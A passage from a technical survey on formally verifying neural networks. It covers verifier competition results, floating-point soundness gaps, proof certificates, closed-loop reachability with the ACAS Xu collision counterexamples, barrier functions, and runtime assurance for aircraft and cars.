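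ACT's results on vision transformers are harder to judge. These networks learn which parts of an image to relate to each other. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer tests, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The competition provides little evidence about whether ACT's 200 proofs are correct, because the developers of the tests had removed almost every image for which they could find a counterexample. They warned that the benchmark might not reveal unsound tools. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but it proved only 35 properties on another image benchmark, where α,β-CROWN proved 127, and it received ten penalties elsewhere.

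Tests with known answers are a better check. The SAT ReLU benchmark turns 100 random 3-SAT problems into networks using an encoding similar to the one in the Reluplex hardness proof. Half of the problems have a solution, and the correct answer is known for every network. SuperSimple received 14 penalties on this benchmark, and CORA received one.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained networks with hidden counterexamples that standard attacks often miss. A verifier that reports a property as proved despite such a counterexample must be wrong. α,β-CROWN's developers proposed a version of this benchmark for the 2026 competition, and their tool's only penalty came from it. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) also constructed problems with known answers. They found several numerical tolerance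 issues and a programming bug in widely used verifiers.

### How large a network can be

The clearest progress is on the ACAS Xu networks. Reluplex took days on some of the properties and never finished others. In 2026 the top three tools each settled all 186 tests within the limit of 116 seconds per test. They found that the property being tested held in 139 tests and failed in 47.

The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and biases). α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. But a network's size is a poor guide to how hard the proof is. Some of the properties allow every pixel to change, while others allow only one to change. When only one pixel changes, most units stay on or stay off whatever its value, so the verifier has far fewer cases to check.

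The two vision transformers are much smaller, with about 70,000 parameters each. Their developers reduced them to two and three layers to make verification feasible, and the networks classify only 60% and 62% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. α,β-CROWN still left 77 of the 200 tests unsolved, even though each pixel could change by at most 1/255.

Benchmarks based on road vehicles and robots have similar limits:

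- **Object detection.** The developers replaced the main part of YOLOv2, a well-known detector, with a much smaller network that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 properties. Each property requires at least one of the network's boxes to keep identifying the object.
- **Traffic signs.** The best of the three networks classifies 96% of German signs correctly. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 robustness properties, and no tool proved any of them.
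- **Camera movement.** Several tools settled 99 of 100 tests on networks that recognise indoor objects from a moving camera. The movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

An engineer who reads that a tool has verified a network with 138 million parameters should ask which inputs the proof covers. A proof about a small network may be much more useful if it covers a wide range of operating conditions.

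### Remaining-life networks from Collins Aerospace

Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, contributed a benchmark closer to an engineering application. Its three networks estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical component from sensor readings taken over time. Airlines could use such estimates to replace a part when it is worn instead of on a fixed schedule, and an airborne version could inform pilots about a component's condition. The networks have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and take 400 to 800 inputs.

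Collins specified three kinds of property:

- **Robustness.** If between 2 and 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%, the estimate must stay close to its original value. This protects against noisy or slightly faulty sensors.
- **Monotonicity.** If certain readings shift steadily in one direction, by 5% to 20%, the estimate must also move in the expected direction. For example, more vibration should not lengthen the predicted life of a bearing.
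- **If-then rules.** If the inputs lie within stated ranges, the estimate must lie within a stated range.

The robustness and monotonicity properties apply only near particular points in the test data. The if-then rules cover whole ranges of inputs, so they are closest to the written requirements of ordinary avionics. Seven tools solved all 62 tests, proving 45 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 17.

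The benchmark dates from 2022. In April 2023, Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a joint report on the same subject, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA). Collins cites it when explaining that such checks matter because they help to show that a network has no unintended behaviour, which tracing cannot do.

### From an engineer's property to a tool's input

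Engineers describe the world in units such as feet and degrees, but networks usually take rescaled numbers. If a network's distance input is (feet − 20,000)/60,000, for example, the range from 1,500 to 1,800 feet becomes −0.3083 to −0.3033. An engineer who makes a mistake in this conversion may get a valid proof about the wrong encounters, and the verifier cannot detect the mistake. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues call the gap between a property people understand and one a verifier accepts the "embedding gap". They developed Vehicle, a language that lets engineers state a property in their own terms and uses software to translate it for the verifier.

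The first version of VNN-LIB widened this gap. It had no precise grammar, so each team wrote its own program to read it, and the tools accepted slightly different versions of the language. It also could not express some useful properties. One benchmark, about an aircraft steering along a taxiway, has a property that compares the network's output with a formula in the inputs. VNN-LIB 1.0 could not state this comparison, so the developers added layers to the network to compute it. Such changes are usually harmless, but they can introduce further mistakes.

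VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers in several programming languages. It can express nonlinear formulas and properties that involve several networks, or several runs of one network. One such property is monotonicity over a whole region, which compares the outputs for two different inputs. A new benchmark tests monotonicity in the ACAS Xu networks, and four tools found counterexamples to all 50 properties. As with Reluplex's counterexamples, engineers have to decide whether the fault is in the networks or in the specification.

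### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most verifiers prove properties of an ideal network that calculates with real numbers, but the computer in a car or aircraft uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to fit a fixed number of bits. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) calls the difference between the ideal network and the running program the "implementation gap".

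Rounding makes the order of additions matter. Just above 2⁵³, ordinary 64-bit floating-point arithmetic can represent only even numbers. If a computer starts with 2⁵³ and adds 1 twice, it rounds each 1 away and the result is still 2⁵³. If it adds the two 1s together first, it gets the correct answer, 2⁵³ + 2.

Some verifiers guard against rounding in their own calculations by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this is not enough. In the example, a verifier that adds the two 1s first gets 2⁵³ + 2 as both its lower and its upper bound. A deployed program that adds in the other order returns 2⁵³, outside those bounds. The order can be hard to predict because parallel processors may change it from one run to the next.

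Szász and colleagues then built networks with hidden components that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic. Such a network behaves normally in the verifier's model but changes its answers on a particular kind of computer. None of the verifiers they tested detected the change.

An attacker would have to build such a network on purpose. In most ordinary networks, rounding has a tiny effect, so the proofs most at risk are those with a margin close to zero. Szász and colleagues also proved that interval bounds remain valid if the verifier uses the same precision and order of operations as the deployed program. This is realistic for a flight computer that always adds in one known order, but less so for a graphics processor. In project slides from the car-parts maker Continental (2026), researchers report a new verifier whose bounds allow for different orders of addition.

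Even simple properties can fail after rounding. SoftSign is a function that some networks use in place of ReLU:

SoftSign(x) = x / (1 + |x|)

In real arithmetic, SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), always increases with x. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, an input of 16,777,216 gives exactly 1, because the computer rounds the denominator down to 16,777,216. For the next representable input, 16,777,218, it rounds the denominator up to 16,777,220, and the result falls to about 0.9999999. A proof that the ideal function is monotonic would therefore not hold for the program. Few networks would receive inputs this large, but a proof should cover every input in its stated set.

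Another option is to verify the program itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) presents NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of C programs that each contain a network, a property and the libraries needed to run it. The correct answers are known in advance. SV-COMP, the main competition for verifiers of ordinary software, has included the collection since its 2026 edition.

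Rounding also complicates the scoring of VNN-COMP. In earlier years, the organisers accepted a counterexample if it came within a small tolerance of violating the property, which meant that even a true property could have an accepted counterexample. For example, the small network used earlier to explain branch and bound has a maximum output of exactly 2, so its output always stays below 2.00005. With a tolerance of 0.0001, an input that gives 2 would still count as a counterexample to that property. One tool could prove the property while another refuted it, and the organisers would have to accept both answers.

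In 2026 the organisers required the input of every counterexample to meet the specification exactly, then ran the network on that input using a fixed version of standard software. If the output violated the property exactly, the counterexample counted as correct and could be used to penalise a tool that had claimed a proof. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still got full points, but no other tool was penalised. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise, because the reference software also rounds its results.

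### Proof certificates

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that no counterexample exists is much harder to check. Large verifiers are complicated programs, and at least one of the best now consists mostly of AI-written code. A proof certificate lets engineers check a verifier's answer without trusting the verifier itself.

For a ReLU network, a certificate can list the branches of the proof and a reason why each branch contains no counterexample. The same small network, whose two inputs lie between −1 and 1, needed three branches to prove that its output y never exceeds 2.5. In the branch where both units are on, y = 2x₁. The certificate gives the multiplier 2 for the constraint x₁ ≤ 1:

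2 × (x₁ ≤ 1) gives 2x₁ ≤ 2, so y ≤ 2

In the branch where A is on and B is off, y = x₁ + x₂. The certificate gives a multiplier of 1 for each of the constraints x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1, and adding them again gives y ≤ 2. In the branch where A is off, linear relaxation gives y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. Multiplying x₁ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 1 by ½ and adding them gives (x₁ − x₂)/2 ≤ 1, so y ≤ 2.

The checker confirms that the branches cover every case, that no multiplier is negative, that the sums are correct and that the bounds used in any relaxation are valid. It does not have to check how the verifier chose the branches or found the multipliers, which is most of the verifier's work. The checker can also calculate with exact fractions, so a rounding error in the verifier cannot make a false proof pass. At worst, the error makes the checker reject the certificate for a true property.

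The checker is much simpler than the verifier, but it may have bugs too. The verifier Marabou, which succeeded Reluplex, can produce certificates, but its original checker had not been formally proven correct. Researchers have since written a checker for Marabou's certificates in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving properties of their code.

Certificates add work to verification, because the verifier has to record a reason for every branch and the checker has to check each one. Hard properties can require very many branches. VNN-COMP does not yet require certificates, though Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal. Certificates would have exposed any false proofs among ACT's 200 results. They would not close the implementation gap, because even an exact checker confirms a property of the ideal network, not of the program that runs on the aircraft.

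## Proving that an aircraft or vehicle under neural control stays safe

Reluplex proved that the ACAS Xu networks command a turn when an intruder is close and straight ahead. A controller that alternated between left and right turns would also satisfy that property, but the aircraft would fly roughly straight into the intruder. Safety therefore depends on the whole sequence of decisions. These decisions are made in a closed loop, in which the network issues an advisory, the aircraft turns, and a second later the network receives a new input that depends on that turn.

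To verify a closed loop, engineers need a model of how the vehicle moves as well as the network. If s is the state of the system, such as the positions, speeds and headings of two aircraft, then one time step of length δ is:

next s = s + δ × (F(s) + u(s) + ε)

F(s) describes how the state changes without control, u(s) is the effect of the network's command, and ε is a disturbance such as wind, which must stay within stated limits.

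### Forward and backward reachability

The reachable set contains all the states a system can get into from its allowed starting states. In forward reachability, a verifier computes every state the system could be in after one step, then after two steps, and so on. If none of these states is unsafe, the system is safe for the number of steps checked. Backward reachability starts with the unsafe states and computes which states could have led to them one step earlier, then two steps earlier, and so on. If none of these is an allowed starting state, the system is also safe.

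Disturbances complicate the backward search, because the same state may lead to a collision in one gust of wind and not in another. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines two backward sets. To prove that a vehicle avoids a collision, engineers need every state that leads to one under at least one disturbance. To prove that it reaches a goal, they need the states that lead there under every disturbance.

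### How errors grow with each step

Exact reachable sets are usually too complicated to compute, so verifiers enclose them in simpler shapes such as boxes. The box must contain every reachable state for the proof to be sound, but it also contains states the vehicle can never reach, and the verifier carries these into the next step.

Suppose a car starts within 1 metre of the centre of its lane and leaves the lane at 2 metres. Its offset from the centre is x, and at each step the controller moves it halfway back:

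u = −x/2, next x = x + u

The car's true offset x halves at each step. But a verifier that bounds x and u separately calculates that x lies between −1 and 1 and u between −0.5 and 0.5, so it bounds the next x between −1.5 and 1.5. This calculation ignores the fact that u is negative whenever x is positive. After two steps the limit is 2.25 metres, so the verifier cannot rule out that the car has left the lane, even though the car is within 25 centimetres of the centre.

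Dividing the states into a grid introduces another error. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) studied an emergency braking system that should stop a car before it hits a stationary vehicle. The grid had 10,000 cells, each covering 0.6 metres of distance and 0.3 metres per second of speed. In the slowest cells, the car moves at most 1.5 centimetres in one step of 0.05 seconds. A car near the edge of its cell can still cross into the next one, and the verifier must treat that entire cell as reachable. If this happens at every step, the reachable set covers 60 metres in about 100 steps and includes a collision. Working one step at a time, Cai and colleagues could not prove a single cell safe, even for a car that was far away and almost stationary.

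They reduced the error by joining several steps into one large network, so the verifier rounded to the grid less often. They proved 384 cells safe with two steps and 2,669 with three. Simulations found collisions from another 3,463 cells. The remaining 3,868 were undecided, and longer sequences took too long to verify.

Cai and colleagues also tried slowing the controller from 20 decisions per second to 10. The undecided share fell from 38.7% to 7.4% because the verifier had fewer steps to cover, but the number of cells with simulated collisions rose by 1.7%.

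Newer tools try to preserve the links between steps. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) extend branch and bound to the entire loop in *Closing the Loop*, so the verifier can split the equations of motion as well as the network's units. They still consider scale the main obstacle, because the best solvers cannot yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear motion of real autonomous vehicles.

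### Collisions in the ACAS Xu prototype

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that an aircraft following the 45 ACAS Xu networks would never collide with an intruder. They deliberately assumed easy conditions, in which the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory instantly and exactly, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. A real system must cope with worse conditions, but it should at least be safe under these.

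An aircraft with speed v, heading θ and turn rate c moves according to:

dx/dt = v cos θ, dy/dt = v sin θ, dθ/dt = c

The sine and cosine make these equations nonlinear. Bak and Tran avoided this by tracking the two components of the velocity instead of the heading:

dvₓ/dt = −c·vᵧ, dvᵧ/dt = c·vₓ

The turn rate is constant during the second between two advisories, so these equations are linear. Multiplying the state by a fixed matrix therefore gives the state one second later, and multiplying by the inverse matrix gives the exact state one second earlier.

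A collision here means a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation. The model checks for this once per second. Every encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the networks' operating range.

Bak and Tran also rounded the state to a grid before giving it to the network. At first they used steps of 500 feet for position, 100 feet per second for speed and 1.5 degrees for heading. A rounded system has only a finite number of possible inputs, so the researchers could run the network on each relevant one instead of analysing its layers. The method therefore works for a network of any size or type, as long as it has few inputs. It has five steps:

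1. Divide the collision states into blocks. Bak and Tran used 4 blocks for position, 11 for the aircraft's own speed, 12 for the intruder's speed, 240 for heading, 5 for the previous advisory and 2 for whether the aircraft were at the same altitude throughout. This gives 1,267,200 blocks.
2. For each block, use the inverse matrix to find where the aircraft were one second earlier.
3. Run the network on every rounded state in that earlier set, and keep only those for which it would have issued the advisory that led to the collision.
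4. Repeat from the remaining states. If none remain, the system cannot reach that block. If any are more than 60,760 feet apart, the search has found a complete path to a collision.
5. Replay that path with the original networks and no rounding. If the aircraft do not collide, make the grid finer and search again.

Bak and Tran proved that this process eventually produces either a proof for the rounded system or a real collision in the original one. On a server with 128 virtual processors, it usually found a real collision in less than a minute. They describe four:

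| Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The network commanded a turn as soon as the intruder was in range, but the aircraft was too slow to get clear |
| 114 | 1,100 | The network turned the aircraft into the intruder's path |
| 964 | 1,198 | The network kept commanding a right turn in the final seconds, and the aircraft came within 499 feet |
| 111 | 390 | The advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn shortly before the collision |

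In the second and most worrying case, the intruder was approaching from behind, and the two aircraft would have passed about 4,250 feet apart if neither had turned. Seven seconds into the encounter, the network commanded a right turn. It kept its own aircraft turning for the next 54 seconds, through almost 90 degrees, until the intruder was 254 feet away.

In the fourth case, the advisory switched just as the intruder crossed directly behind the aircraft. The likely cause is the network's input for the intruder's bearing, which runs from −180 to 180 degrees and jumps from one end of that range to the other at this crossing.

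Developers often judge collision-avoidance systems by how much they reduce collisions across many simulated encounters. A system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened. Random simulation is also poor at finding rare failures. Bak and Tran ran 150 million random encounters at a shared altitude and found about 17 collisions per 1.5 million. In another 150 million encounters with changing vertical separation, they found about seven in total. The aircraft using the system flew no faster than 453 feet per second in any of these collisions, but the backward search found collisions at 882 and 964 feet per second.

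Most of the failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. Using a finer grid of 250 feet and 50 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe in about 32 minutes by checking 3.7 million blocks. They found the third collision in the table at speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second.

This proof has little practical use by itself, because 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles per hour, faster than an airliner normally cruises. It also covers only the rounded system. A designer could make it apply to the aircraft's software by building in the same rounding, which would probably reduce performance slightly. The counterexamples occur in the original networks, without rounding. But those networks are a compressed version of an early prototype, so the collisions do not show that the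 deployed ACAS Xu is unsafe.

### Lyapunov and barrier functions

Engineers can sometimes avoid computing reachable sets by finding a certificate, a function whose value shows that the system stays safe. A barrier function B gives each state a number and must meet three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state
- if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(next x) ≤ 0

If B starts at or below zero, it stays at or below zero, so the system cannot reach an unsafe state however long it runs.

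Take the car in its lane again, but with a more realistic controller. Suppose a verifier has shown that, for any offset up to 2 metres, the network moves the car back towards the centre by between 20% and 80% of the offset. Wind can also push the car by up to 0.1 metres per step. Then:

|next x| ≤ 0.8|x| + 0.1

Let B(x) = x² − 1, where x is the car's offset from the lane centre in metres. The car starts within 1 metre of the centre, where B is at most 0. It is unsafe beyond 2 metres, where B is greater than 3. From any offset up to 1 metre, the next offset is at most 0.9 metres, so B is at most 0.81 − 1 = −0.19. All three conditions hold, so the car never leaves its lane.

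A Lyapunov function V shows that a system settles at a target, here x = 0:

- V(0) = 0
- V(x) > 0 for every other state
- V(next x) < V(x) for every other state

If V and the system's motion are continuous, and the system stays within a bounded region where these conditions hold, the state approaches the target. Without wind, V(x) = x² works for the car, because the next value is at most 0.64x². With wind, the third condition fails near the centre, because a gust can move a centred car. V is then certain to fall only when 0.8|x| + 0.1 < |x|, or when the offset is more than 0.5 metres. Engineers can therefore prove that the car settles to within about half a metre of the centre, but no closer.

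For systems that change continuously, the conditions use rates of change instead of steps. V must satisfy dV/dt < 0 away from the target, and it is enough for B to satisfy dB/dt < 0 wherever B = 0.

The last condition in each list concerns a single step, so errors do not build up over time. Finding the function is the difficult part. A simple square works for a car in a lane, but there is no obvious equivalent for two aircraft and 45 networks. Researchers can train another network as the certificate and use a verifier to check the conditions. If they fail to find a certificate, the system may still be safe. But no barrier function can exist for ACAS Xu over its full range of speeds under Bak and Tran's model, because the collisions they found are reachable.

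### What current tools can prove

Developers of closed-loop verifiers compare them each year at ARCH-COMP, a "friendly competition" that does not rank the tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for neural controllers. Four tools attempted 12 benchmarks, some with several versions. A dash in the table means the report lists no result.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
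|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Proved, 3.2 s | Proved, 2.9 s | Proved, 0.1 s | Proved, 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor reaching and holding a height | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | – | Unknown |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | – | Not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training | Proved, 2.3 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 7.6 s |
| Balancing a pendulum | Proved, 4.1 s | Proved, 0.6 s | Disproved, under 0.1 s | Proved, 4.1 s |
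| Airplane | Disproved, 6.8 s | Disproved, 6.1 s | – | Disproved, 1.9 s |
| Spacecraft docking | Unknown | – | – | Unknown |

In the cruise-control test, the car ahead suddenly slows down, and the controller has to maintain a gap of 10 metres plus the distance its own car travels in 1.4 seconds. At 30 metres per second, the required gap is 52 metres. The proof covers the next five seconds, with the cars starting about 80 to 100 metres apart.

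The pendulum result shows how much a proof can depend on timing. The benchmark's controller updates its command every 0.05 seconds. immrax can model only a controller that updates continuously, and under that assumption the same network fails.

Another benchmark involves a vertical collision-avoidance system related to ACAS Xu. The aircraft starts about 130 feet above an intruder, descending towards it, and must stay more than 100 feet away vertically for ten seconds. For an initial descent rate of 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the aircraft would stay safe if the pilot always chose the middle of the permitted accelerations, but they found a violation if the pilot always chose the worst permitted one, which a proof that assumes a typical pilot would miss.

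For the navigation robot, CORA was about 180 times faster on a network trained on sets of states instead of individual points.

The docking benchmark remains unsolved because its speed limit depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft. Simulations suggest the controller is stable, but CORA's reachable set grows until it is too large to be useful. JuliaReach could prove safety after halving the range of starting speeds.

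The 2026 results are essentially the same as those from 2025, except that JuliaReach is faster on several benchmarks. The controllers are small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Each receives the vehicle's state as a short list of numbers, unlike a controller that works from camera images.

### Replacing the camera with a generative model

An engineer can specify every position within 10 metres of a runway's centreline, but not every image a camera might record from those positions. Without the set of possible images, a verifier cannot determine which commands the controller might give.

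Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, dealt with this by replacing the camera with a generative network. Their controller steers a small Cessna along a runway at 5 metres per second. It uses a wing-mounted camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline, p, and its heading error, θ, and then sets the steering angle:

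steering angle = −0.74p − 0.44θ

The researchers trained the generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, each reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. The generator takes p, θ and two numbers for other variation, such as whether a painted dash is visible. Connecting it to the controller produced a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. A verifier could then calculate the range of steering commands in each of 16,384 cells.

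The aircraft provably stays on the runway from any starting position across the runway's width, provided its initial heading error is reasonably small. If that error is at most 10 degrees, the aircraft also reaches a region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

As with the fog model, these guarantees cover only images the generator can produce. All the training images came from one 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway, so the proof does not cover snow, night or another airport. The generator can also miss images from its own training data. One early version produced no views in which a painted dash was visible, so a proof based on it would not have covered those views. The researchers checked for such gaps by measuring the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator could make. They also narrowed the range of the two extra inputs because extreme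 values produced unrealistic pictures, but this reduced the set of images the proof covers.

The emergency braking system that Cai and colleagues studied also uses a generator in place of its camera. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) proved 6,536 of the 10,000 cells in its greyscale version safe and found collisions from the other 3,464. They used backward reachability to prove 3,774 of the safe cells, and the whole analysis took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor.

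Most of the collisions are unavoidable whatever the controller does. In this model, full braking slows the car by about 7.9 metres per second every second, so a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs about 57 metres to stop. By the same calculation, a collision is unavoidable from nearly a third of the grid, and the verifier found collisions from 35% of the cells.

For a colour version, Akinwande and colleagues built a new generator with extra inputs that represent physical conditions such as lighting, so a proof over a range of those inputs corresponds to a range of conditions that an engineer can name. The new generator reproduced unseen simulator images more accurately than the earlier one, with 29,000 parameters instead of 3.86 million. Akinwande and colleagues settled more than 80% of the cells in 550 hours and had not yet analysed most of the rest.

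They achieved this with a simpler vision network than the benchmark's original one. The original estimates distance more accurately, with an average error of 0.17 metres compared with 0.38, but is much harder to verify. In about 10 hours of computing, they could prove 120 cells safe with the simpler network but only 10 with the original. A designer may therefore have to choose between a more accurate network and one with a more complete proof.

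Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their generators only on simulated images, and there is no formal guarantee that a generator matches the real camera it replaces. The vehicle still needs other protection, such as a monitor that can override the controller.

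## Keeping an unproved network inside proved limits

Runtime assurance lets a vehicle use a network that no verifier can yet prove safe. As the vehicle operates, a trusted monitor checks each action the network proposes, and a simpler, verified backup takes over if the action could be dangerous.

The method also works with human controllers. Some US Air Force F-16 fighters have a system that takes control from the pilot when a crash into the ground is imminent, performs a recovery manoeuvre, and returns control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), the aviation standard for runtime assurance, includes this system as an example in which the pilot is the unverified component.

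### What engineers have to prove

Suppose engineers have found a set S of states from which the backup can always keep the vehicle safe, and the vehicle starts in S. At each time step:

1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts every state the vehicle could be in after that action, allowing for disturbances and delays.
3. If all of these states are in S, the vehicle carries out the action.
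4. If any of them is outside S, the backup acts instead.

An accepted action keeps the vehicle in S. If an action is rejected, the backup takes over from a state in S, where the backup works. The same reasoning applies at each later step, so the vehicle stays safe whatever the learned controller proposes.

This argument requires two main proofs. The first must show that the monitor switches to the backup early enough, so its predictions must include the real next state and leave time for sensing, computing and switching. The second must show that the backup is safe from every state in S. Engineers must also verify the monitor and the switch, but they do not need to prove anything about the network.

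The backup can also be much less capable than the network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this difference in capability as fundamental to the method. A backup that can only brake is enough for a self-driving car in a city, if braking is safe from every state in S.

### Switching to a backup controller

The oldest version of this approach is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. It has a high-performance controller, a safe controller and a monitor that switches between them. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while a system was running.

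ASTM, an international standards body, wrote its version for unmanned aircraft and added an input manager, which checks sensor data before the monitor or the backup uses it. Designers also set two limits. Crossing the inner limit starts the backup, and crossing the outer one means the runtime assurance has failed. The space between them must be wide enough for the system to detect the problem, switch to the backup and recover.

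Designers must work out where this protection applies. If R₁, R₂ and so on are the sets of states from which each backup can recover, and M₁, M₂ and so on are the sets in which each monitor can detect misbehaviour, then:

coverage = (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

The system may operate only where at least one monitor and one backup work. ASTM also recommends setting an acceptable false-alarm rate and preventing rapid switching back and forth, and it advises against using runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed controller.

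*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) shows how hard it is to know when to switch from a learned controller to a backup. The researchers built a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its planned path along a sidewalk. Its learned controller imitates recorded driving, and its two backups are versions of a simple path-following rule. The researchers used forward reachability to find the states from which each backup returns to the path without exceeding the limit. These states depend on how sharply the path bends, so each range of curvature has its own set. While the robot drives, the monitor uses only the sets for the bends just ahead, which gives the learned controller more freedom than a single set that must hold for every bend.

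In a simulation that used the same equations as the proof, the monitor kept the robot safe by predicting one step ahead. It had to predict further ahead in a more realistic simulator, which included effects that the equations left out, and experiments with the real robot required a similar look-ahead. The proof established where the backups work for the modelled robot, but the researchers needed experiments to find out how early the real one had to switch to a backup.

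### A safe following distance

For a car following another car, the switching point can be a distance. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules proposed by Intel's Mobileye, defines the smallest safe gap as:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is its maximum acceleration, b is the braking it can be relied on to apply, and B is the front car's maximum braking. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

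The formula describes a worst case in which the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car may do anything during its response time, and *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that the worst option is to accelerate at the maximum rate. The rear car then brakes at b until it stops. The first two terms are the distance it covers before braking, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

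With both cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), a response time of 0.5 s, possible acceleration of 2 m/s², own braking of 4 m/s² and front-car braking of 8 m/s²:

d = 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² + 21²/8 − 20²/16
= 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 ≈ 40.4 m

This is about two seconds of travel. Changing the assumptions moves the result a long way:

| Change from the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Response time of 1 s | 56.5 m |
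| No acceleration during the response | 35.0 m |
| Own braking of 6 m/s² | 22.0 m |
| Own braking of 3 m/s² | 58.8 m |
| Front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 32.0 m |
| Both cars at 30 m/s | 79.1 m |
| Wet road that halves both cars' braking | 70.5 m |
| Front car stops instantly, for example by hitting a truck | 65.4 m |

Assuming that the rear car can brake at 6 m/s² rather than 4 roughly halves the required following distance, but the guarantee fails if worn tyres or rain reduce the braking to 4. *ScenePilot* (2026) attributes the conservatism of RSS distances mainly to the response time and the cautious braking assumptions. Less cautious values for either make the car more useful, but real conditions are then more likely to violate the assumptions and invalidate the proof.

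A monitor can compare the measured gap with d and start braking as soon as the gap becomes too small. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally proves that this response prevents a collision with a car ahead that obeys the assumptions, and gives a similar proof for cars driving towards each other. These proofs cover the braking rule whether or not a neural network drives the rest of the time.

According to *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022), RSS aims to guarantee that a car will not cause an accident, rather than that it will never be in one. For example, a car that stops correctly can still be hit from behind.

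### Filtering each action

Switching can be abrupt. A safety filter instead changes the proposed action as little as possible.

Take the car that must stay within 1 metre of its lane centre while the wind pushes it by up to 0.1 metres per step. If x is its offset and u is the steering correction, the filter requires:

−0.9 ≤ x + u ≤ 0.9

Suppose the car is 0.8 metres from the centre and the network proposes moving it another 0.3 metres outwards. The filter applies the closest permitted correction, which is 0.1 metres. If the network proposes moving 0.2 metres back towards the centre, the filter leaves the command unchanged. The barrier function from the earlier example, x² − 1, therefore never rises above zero. For more complicated vehicles, the filter usually solves a small optimisation problem at every step to find the closest safe command.

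It is hard to find a barrier function for a fighter jet, partly because its controls have limits. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoided writing one down. Their filter repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state and records h, the smallest safety margin along the way, which also depends on whether the manoeuvre reaches a safe end state. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup's:

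command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β sets how quickly the filter shifts control to the backup as the margin h shrinks. The backup's weight is about 5% when βh is 3, 37% when βh is 1, and 100% when h reaches zero. The backup is a level 180-degree turn, which takes the aircraft away from a forbidden area.

Singletary and colleagues tested the filter on a modified F-16 in 14 scenarios over five flights in September 2024. A human pilot tried to break the limits, which included an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a boundary on the map and a maximum of 4 g. The aircraft stayed within the altitude limits and the boundary in every test. It exceeded the g limits by fractions of a g because the real aircraft responded to commands in a more complicated way than the model.

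The tests also showed the filter's drawbacks. It began to intervene relatively far from the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against the limit. A filter enforces only the limits engineers give it, and this one neither modelled nor limited the rapid losses of airspeed that occurred in some tests.

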